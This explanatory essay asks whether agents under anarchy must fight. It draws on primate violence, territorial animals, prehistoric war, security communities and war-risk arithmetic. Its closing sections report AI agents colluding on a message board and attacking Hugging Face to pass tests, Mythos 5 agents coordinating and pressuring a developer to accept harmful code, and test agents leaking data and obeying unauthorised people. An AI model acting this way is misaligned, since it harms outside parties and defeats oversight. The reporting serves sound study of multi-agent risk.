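The winners, the Ngogo chimpanzees, later turned on each other. Their community grew to about 200, which is unusually large, and its members belonged to two loose clusters, Western and Central. Chimpanzees from both clusters shared a territory, groomed each other and faced outsiders together. On 24 June 2015, a Western party heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and ran, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. The primatologist Aaron Sandel, who was watching, said in Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* that nobody had seen anything like it there before.

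By 2018 the clusters had become separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central one. From then until 2024, Western chimpanzees killed seven adult males and 17 infants of the Central group, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). These known deaths average more than three a year. Another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared without having seemed ill, and Scientific American reports at least two more attacks since 2024.

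The smaller Western group of chimpanzees killed members of the larger Central group. ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* reports the researchers' suggestion that the Western group's close and lasting friendships outweighed its lack of numbers. This is compatible with the imbalance-of-power explanation, which depends on how many chimpanzees from each side are present at an attack, not on total group size. Ten Western males who stay together would outnumber a lone Central male.

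Sandel suspects that the community's size, competition over food and mates, changes of alpha male, and the deaths of adults who had linked the clusters all strained the community. He can't separate these causes with a single case. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split permanently only about once in 500 years. The only earlier report of such a split, from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, is in doubt because researchers there gave the animals bananas.

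The killings show that decades of cooperation can end in deadly conflict, even among animals without ideology or language. The earlier cooperation need not have been a pretence. The clusters lived together for the first two decades of the study, and some chimpanzees changed clusters or mated across them. If Sandel is right about the adults who died, the peace depended on particular friendships, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both sides were always waiting to strike.

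### Bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to people as chimpanzees are, and their groups often mix. Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck watched two communities, with 31 adults in total, at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The communities met 95 times in two years and spent a fifth of the observation time together. Some meetings lasted more than two weeks, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Like humans, some bonobos cooperate with outsiders*. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that 10 percent of grooming, 6 percent of food sharing and 15 percent of alliances against a third bonobo were between members of different communities.

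A few bonobos accounted for much of this cooperation. Harvard Gazette's *Bonobos offer insight into evolution of cooperation* (2023) describes them as links between the groups, a role the adults who died at Ngogo may also have played.

Bonobos are sometimes aggressive toward each other. *Food Sharing across Borders* reports the first known case of bonobos sharing meat with another community, but it also notes that observers at a different site, Lomako, saw physical aggression in a third of meetings between communities. *Oxytocin activity is not linked to out-group prosociality in wild bonobos* found that females from different communities regularly join forces to attack males.

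In August 2024, an attack between bonobo groups led to a death for the first time on record. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one Kokolopori community attacked a mother from another at a fruiting vine. Members of the attackers' community then carried off her 52-day-old daughter, who died the next day. One of the attackers had held the infant's head to her own nipples as if to nurse her. Gareta García and colleagues think the death was a by-product of the attack, not its purpose. After the attack, the two communities stayed together for the rest of the day and nested near each other that evening.

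Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing in 92 years of watching four bonobo communities, compared with about 21 expected if bonobos killed as often as the chimpanzees in the same study. But this contrast depends on eastern chimpanzees, because western chimpanzees killed so much less often that their rate did not differ significantly from that of bonobos. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* likewise warns against calling one species peaceful and the other violent, because groups within each species differ.

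Food may explain part of the difference. Where there is enough food in one place, bonobos and western chimpanzees can travel in larger parties, so attackers seldom find a victim alone. Bonobo groups also meet peacefully more often when food is abundant. Another possible reason is that female bonobos can reach high rank, and males do not force them to mate. Nobody has been able to change one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so it is still unclear how much food and female power each matter.

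### Neighbours and strangers

Many animals that defend a territory are less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers, which biologists call the dear-enemy effect. Werba, Stuckert and colleagues (2022), in *Stranger danger*, collected 138 studies of 105 species and found that the effect is common, but that existing data can't establish what causes it.

One explanation for the dear enemy effect is that a neighbour is less of a threat than a stranger, because the neighbour already has a territory and the stranger may need one. Another is that animals save effort by not reacting to a rival they know well. *The role of neighbours in territorial systems* (Temeles, 1994) found the effect mostly in animals that breed on their territories rather than only feed there, which supports the threat explanation. *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect*, a 2026 study of two species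 of tit, also says that most of the evidence favours the threat explanation.

The effect reverses where neighbours are the greater danger. *Dear enemies or nasty neighbors* (Christensen and Radford, 2018) compares two group-living animals. Green woodhoopoes, an African bird, react less to the calls of neighbouring groups than to those of strangers. A neighbouring group that wins a quarrel feeds on the losers' land for a while and goes home, whereas strangers have taken whole territories for good. Banded mongooses react more strongly to the scent of neighbours than to that of strangers. Neighbours may kill them or take their land, while strangers usually come in small parties looking for a new home. Some biologists think this "nasty-neighbour" pattern is the more common one in social species, but too few studies exist to be sure.

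Dear enemies also tolerate each other only under certain conditions. When researchers repeatedly left a neighbour's droppings inside a European rabbit's territory, the rabbit reacted more and more strongly. Song sparrows stop treating neighbours more mildly than strangers while their mates are fertile, because a neighbour may then father the chicks. Crowding also matters. Orange-crowned warblers were more aggressive to neighbours than to strangers in a dense population, but less aggressive to neighbours in a sparse one. These animals compete for the same things all their lives, and they adjust how much they fight to what a particular rival could take from them. Physical fights are usually a last resort, as the Hawk–Dove model would predict.

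### War before states

Humans lived without states for most of their history, so prehistory should show how anarchy affects them. The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that societies without states fought often and lost a larger share of their people to war than modern states do. In 2009 the economist Samuel Bowles estimated from graves and from accounts of recent hunter-gatherers that war caused about 14 percent of deaths.

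Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg concluded in 2013 that mobile foragers, the people whose way of life most resembles that of early humans, kill each other but seldom make war. They examined 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies. Lone killers committed more than half of them, and most of the killings grew out of personal quarrels, family disputes, punishments or accidents. Almost half occurred in one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

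The two sides disagree partly over whom to count. Critics of Bowles point out that settlers, not other foragers, killed some of the victims in his figures, for example among the Ache of Paraguay. Defenders of Keeley's view reply that governments had often already suppressed the fighting by the time anthropologists arrived. Evidence from graves avoids that problem but is skewed toward violence, because archaeologists are more likely to notice cemeteries full of wounded skeletons. At Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan more than 13,000 years old, about two thirds of the 61 people buried had injuries, some healed and some fresh. That suggests repeated attacks over years, but we can't tell from it how many groups of the time lived peacefully.

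Even Bowles's figure doesn't show how many neighbouring groups fought each other. If 3 percent of adults die each year and war causes 14 percent of those deaths, an adult has about a 0.4 percent chance of dying in war in a given year. A group could lose adults at that rate by fighting one neighbour while trading with four others. The share of pairs of neighbouring groups at peace matters more to the claim that agents must fight than the share of deaths caused by war, but nobody has a good estimate of the share at peace for prehistory.

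In *The evolution of peace*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki takes a position between the two sides. He argues that people have cooperated across group boundaries for as long as 300,000 years, but that the conditions for lasting peace appeared only within the past 100,000 and coexisted with occasional violence. Peace is difficult because one young man who raids for his own benefit can start a war that nobody else wants. Groups therefore need ways to restrain their own members, much like the groups that Fearon and Laitin describe. Glowacki finds it ironic that the institutions that let large groups keep the peace also let them fight larger wars.

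### Homo sapiens and Neanderthals

The closest precedent in the human past for a meeting of two kinds of intelligent agent is that of *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals, which ended with the Neanderthals extinct. *Homo sapiens* had reached central Europe by about 47,000 years ago and Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so the two shared the continent for several thousand years, although they may seldom have met in any one place.

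Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and genetic work published in 2024 dates most of the interbreeding to a period of about 7,000 years that ended roughly 43,500 years ago. This evidence rules out the idea that the two groups always avoided each other or killed each other on sight, but it can't show whether their encounters were friendly.

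There is very little direct evidence that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* fought each other. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq has a cut on one rib that may have come from a light thrown spear, a weapon that some researchers associate with *Homo sapiens*. An accident or another Neanderthal could also have caused it. No one has found a battlefield or mass grave from a war between the two groups.

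Several explanations of the Neanderthals' extinction don't involve violence. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered and often inbred populations, which bad luck or a change of climate could have wiped out. *Homo sapiens* may have displaced them by using the same game and shelter more efficiently, a process called competitive exclusion. A small disadvantage would have been enough, since a population of 5,000 that shrinks by 2 percent per generation falls below 50 after 228 generations, or about 5,700 years. In 2017 Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that even with no disadvantage, Neanderthals could have vanished if more *Homo sapiens* kept arriving from Africa while local groups died out at random.

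None of these accounts rules out raids, and several causes probably worked together. The case is alarming for anyone who expects different kinds of agent to coexist forever, because the outcome was the same as after a lost war. But it is much stronger evidence that sharing a space can threaten an agent's survival than that the agents must fight.

### Neighbours that stopped preparing for war

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his colleagues described groups of countries that had stopped preparing to fight each other, which suggests that cooperation under anarchy can be more than armed waiting. They called such a group a security community, because its members are confident that they will settle their disputes without force. The community is "pluralistic" when its members keep separate governments, as the United States and Canada do, with no common authority to enforce the peace.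 One sign of such a community is that its members no longer plan, deploy or build fortifications against each other, even if they keep armies for other purposes.

The United States and Canada once planned for war with each other. In 1921 a Canadian officer drew up a plan to seize American cities if war seemed near, and in 1930 the United States approved War Plan Red, which included an invasion of Canada. Both countries later dropped these plans. Norway and Sweden mobilised their armies when their union broke up in 1905. They then agreed on a demilitarised zone along the border, Norway tore down its border forts, and the two countries have not fought each other since.

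A realist can object that something outside the pair explains such friendships. After 1945, France and West Germany had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and American troops protected both and kept them from attacking each other, so on this view they did not really live under anarchy. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that Europe would become more dangerous if the superpowers withdrew. The Soviet Union disappeared the next year and France and Germany stayed friends, so the common enemy can't be the whole explanation. But American troops stayed in Europe, so his prediction about their withdrawal remains untested.

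The objection works less well for Norway and Sweden, which made peace more than forty years before Norway joined NATO and gained an American guarantee. It also fits Argentina and Brazil poorly. They had been rivals with secretive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, although no invader threatened them both. A different objection applies to the United States and Canada. Canada may have stopped preparing for a war with the United States because it could not hope to win.

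Security communities can also decay. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump said he would use "economic force" to join Canada to the United States. He ruled out military force, but realists can fairly cite the remark as a reminder that a neighbour's intentions may change with its leader. Deutsch's cases show that neighbours can go for generations without hedging against each other militarily, but not that this will last forever. Because Deutsch was looking for successes, his cases also don't show how often other pairs could do the same.

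### Does a small risk make war certain?

If the yearly risk of war stays steady, a supporter of the claim can accept all these years of peace and still be right that war will come eventually. At 1 percent a year, the chance of war within 200 years is 87 percent. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, war may never come if the risk shrinks fast enough.

To see how fast is fast enough, let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risk in each successive year. The chance of lasting peace is

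(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

As long as war is not certain in any single year, the chance that it never comes stays above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and each year's risk is 5 percent smaller than the last. The risks then add up to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance that war ever comes is about 18 percent.

The table compares these cases with three others. In the first, the risk falls in the same way but never drops below 0.05 percent, the rate for ethnic groups in Africa. In the second, the risk is 0.05 percent from the start. In the third, it is 1 percent divided by the year number, which gives 0.5 percent in year 2 and 0.01 percent in year 100.

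| Yearly risk of war | Within 200 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 percent | 87 percent | over 99.9 percent | certain |
| Starts at 1 percent, falls by 5 percent a year | 18 percent | 18 percent | 18 percent |
| Falls the same way, but never below 0.05 percent | 23 percent | 48 percent | certain |
| Always 0.05 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | certain |
| 1 percent divided by the number of the year | 6 percent | 7 percent | certain |

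In the last case war is eventually certain, but it would take about 10³⁰ years for the chance of one to reach one half, and the universe is little more than 10¹⁰ years old. "Inevitable in the long run" can therefore be true but of no practical interest. Anyone who uses the phrase as a warning has to say how high the risk is and how fast it is falling.

The evidence on whether wars between states have become less frequent is mixed. The political scientist J. David Singer counted 50 wars between states from 1816 to 1965, each with more than 1,000 battle deaths, and found no long-run trend in how often they occurred. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel studied conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that they began much less often after 1950. These results are compatible, since only the last 15 years of Singer's period came after 1950. But in 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated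 that the long absence of very large wars would have to last another century or more before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

The risk of war between any two states can also fall while wars become more common overall. Harrison (2011) reports that the yearly chance of conflict between two given states rose from 1870 to 1914 and has fallen since 1950, yet the number of countries at war at any one time has increased. This is possible partly because there are many more states. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs and 190 form 17,955, so the risk per pair would have to fall by more than nine tenths to keep the expected number of warring pairs the same.

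## What AI agents have done to one another in real use

In all these experiments, researchers chose the AI agents' goals and how the agents could harm each other. In ordinary use, agents get their goals from owners who aren't testing for conflict, so the agents' behavior there is a better guide to how often fights start without encouragement.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together. They are in conflict when their goals partly differ and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing a shared lake as well as fighting. Collusion is cooperation that others don't want, usually because it harms someone outside the group.

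Miscoordination can look like hostility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a simulation with one AI model trained on American driving rules (pull right for an ambulance) and another trained on Indian rules (pull left). Although neither model had any reason to block the ambulance, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

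### Were Wikipedia's bots fighting?

Wikipedia has used bots, programs that make routine edits, for more than twenty years. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. Over the decade, the average bot on the English edition undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits 3 times. Some of the exchanges between bots went on for years. But bots make far more edits than people do, and a smaller share of their edits undo someone else's work.

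In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined edits in which one bot undid another's work and concluded that most were not fights. For example, Xqbot and DarknessBot used the same code to redirect readers of a page on relations between Japan and the United States to the current title of the main article. Human editors renamed that article and later changed the name back. One bot updated the redirect after the first change and the other after the second, which undid the first bot's edit.

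Geiger and Halfaker examined about 562,000 cases in seven language editions of Wikipedia in which one bot undid another's edit to an article. In 94 percent of them, the other bot never undid an edit in return on that article. They estimate that at most 4 percent of the cases were real conflicts, and more probably about 0.5 percent. The lower figure excludes exchanges in which a bot took 180 days or more to respond. Both researchers had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which may have made them sympathetic to its bots, but they published their data and code. Their estimate is more convincing than a raw count because it considers the edits' purpose.

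Some bots did work against each other. Mathbot and FrescoBot undid each other's edits 41 times on one page between 2010 and 2012, because their developers had programmed them to write links differently. In 2016 AnomieBOT and CyberBot II did so 396 times across 15 pages. Both were supposed to repair references, but a fault made CyberBot II damage them, so this was miscoordination by the definition above. The developers had no quarrel, and CyberBot II's developer quickly fixed the fault.

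These Wikipedia bots could not hold a grudge or want to survive. A committee had to approve each bot's task, and any administrator could block a bot that misbehaved. Their record therefore shows that programs can get in each other's way for years without being rivals, but it can't show what rivals would do without an authority over them.

### Racing for the same trade

Trading programs in cryptocurrency markets are rivals because often only one of them can profit from an opportunity. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that looked for mismatched prices on Ethereum, a network that records transactions in batches. The operators who assembled the batches usually put the highest-fee transactions first, so the bots tried to outbid each other.

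In November 2018, someone offered to buy a token at ten times its market price, apparently because of a typing error. Two bots competed for the trade, raising the fees they offered more than fivefold in under five seconds. The winner took in about $267 and paid a fee of about $5, while the loser paid roughly $1.50 for its failed attempt. The conflict was mild, but the bots could have saved most of these fees by agreeing in advance on who would take the trade.

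The bots kept bidding for about nine seconds after the winning bid. Had the auction lasted until they stopped, the fee would have been about $339, more than the trade was worth. Yet across the contested trades that Daian and colleagues measured, winners on average kept most of the revenue. The researchers suggest that the bots may have been cooperating without any agreement, by holding down fees at the operators' expense.

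*When Priority Fails* (2025) examined five newer networks and found that bots competed on speed, sent many transactions that failed, and rarely offered extra fees. Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, studied a network called Base, where some bots make repeated attempts to find a profitable trade. These bots accounted for 23 percent of this kind of trading but 95 percent of the failed attempts, and they used a fifth of the network's computing capacity. After Base began ordering transactions in smaller groups and raised its minimum fee, failed attempts took up a smaller share of that capacity.

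These programs fit the premise of scarcity better than most deployed agents do, and competition between them wastes resources. But a bot that loses a trade can try for the next one, and its rival doesn't gain the power to destroy it. The operators of Base could also reduce the waste by changing the rules, even if the bots don't trust each other.

It is much harder to find documented cases from 2025 and 2026 of language-model agents obstructing each other in ordinary use than in experiments, although Anthropic modelled its sabotage experiment on behaviour it had seen in deployment.

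### When separate agents join forces

Pricing programs are an early example of possible collusion outside the laboratory. Many German petrol stations adopted them from 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that profit margins then rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. The programs may have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, as the agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment seem to have done, but higher margins alone don't prove collusion.

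In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on a shared message board during their separate tests, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Leech and Fraser's *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that month, so only a small minority found the board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

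In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents in separate test runs coordinated with each other, though here too they were supposed to work independently, and how the model pressured an outside software developer to accept harmful code.

The agents in both cases helped each other without being told to, which counts against the idea that agents are automatically rivals. But they were not competing for a single prize, so the cases show only that agents can cooperate under anarchy when their interests are compatible.

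Peace among AI agents can make them more dangerous to everyone else. Hugging Face suffered a damaging conflict with agents that were at peace with each other. The agents attacked it to find out how to pass their tests, much as the thesis of instrumental convergence would predict. Anderson points out that agents used attack methods that others had shared, so some may have done things they could not have done alone.

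Anderson also thinks that such groups will tend to form around ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal needs less help. He admits that the evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's agents never moved on from trying to pass their tests. An agent was also unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have grown more by attracting agents inclined to misbehave than by corrupting well-behaved ones.

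OpenAI believes, probably correctly, that its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work under the direction of other agents. Anderson warns that training agents to compete could cause the opposite problem, with more conflict and more attempts to gain power over others. If so, developers may have to choose how much of each problem to accept, unless they can train agents to recognise when cooperation is welcome.

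### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested AI agents live, in conditions closer to everyday use than those of most experiments. In February 2026 they gave six agents their own computers, email accounts and lasting memory, and let them talk to people and other agents on the messaging service Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

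They often succeeded. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed private information and passed unsafe practices on to each other. One agreed to keep a secret for someone other than its owner, then disabled its own email program when that person pressed it to delete an email containing the secret. Shapira and colleagues don't list fights between agents over resources among the main harms they saw.

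This absence is weak evidence of peaceful intentions. Each agent had its own computer and storage, so the agents had little to fight over, and they rarely acted without a person prompting them. This was also a test rather than ordinary deployment, and Shapira and colleagues left out recommended security measures and encouraged people to cause trouble. They wanted to find out what could go wrong rather than how often it does.

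### How much the record can show

Few incidents are public, and those that are may not be typical. An attack on another company makes the news, but two agents deleting each other's files may not, especially if their owner would find it embarrassing. Companies also control much of the evidence. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) found gaps in what OpenAI disclosed when it published its own findings.

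METR has documented dozens of other cases in which agents acted against the wishes of their developers or users. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. A log would help, but it would leave out agents that shared a computer and did nothing to each other.

The agents' situation also limits what we can learn from their behaviour. Most serve an owner who pays for their electricity and computing and can switch them off however well they compete. Many, like the Mythos 5 agents, are copies of one model, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that such agents may predict each other more easily. Agents from rival companies might trust each other less.

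### What a fair test would need

Deployed agents would come much closer to the premises of the original claim if they had to earn the resources that kept them running, there weren't enough resources for all of them, and no owner or platform could stop them from attacking each other. They would also need to be unsure of each other's plans, which is probably the easiest condition to meet.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how anarchy could increase as agents spread. In some systems one organisation governs every agent, and in others several organisations agree on common rules. In what the paper calls open environments, agents meet on public networks with no central authority. Only open environments come close to the anarchy premise, and even there each agent may still have an owner who can shut it down.

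*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no group of AI agents is yet a society in the full sense. A society would need agents that pursue their own or their users' objectives, make their own decisions, live under shared rules, and interact in large numbers over a long time. Trading programs fall short because they carry out strategies that people wrote, so any rivalry is between the firms that run them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, but nobody can tell from the agents' public posts how much their users told them to do.

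A society that met all these conditions would not test the claim by itself, because shared rules are the opposite of anarchy. But Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn each condition into a variable they can adjust and measure, such as how many actions an agent may take or how often a platform checks on it. They also propose studying what agents do when their interests clash over limited resources. Researchers could then weaken enforcement step by step while keeping the agents' needs the same, and record what share of the pairs that could fight do so, what each side loses, and whether fighting stops when enforcement returns.
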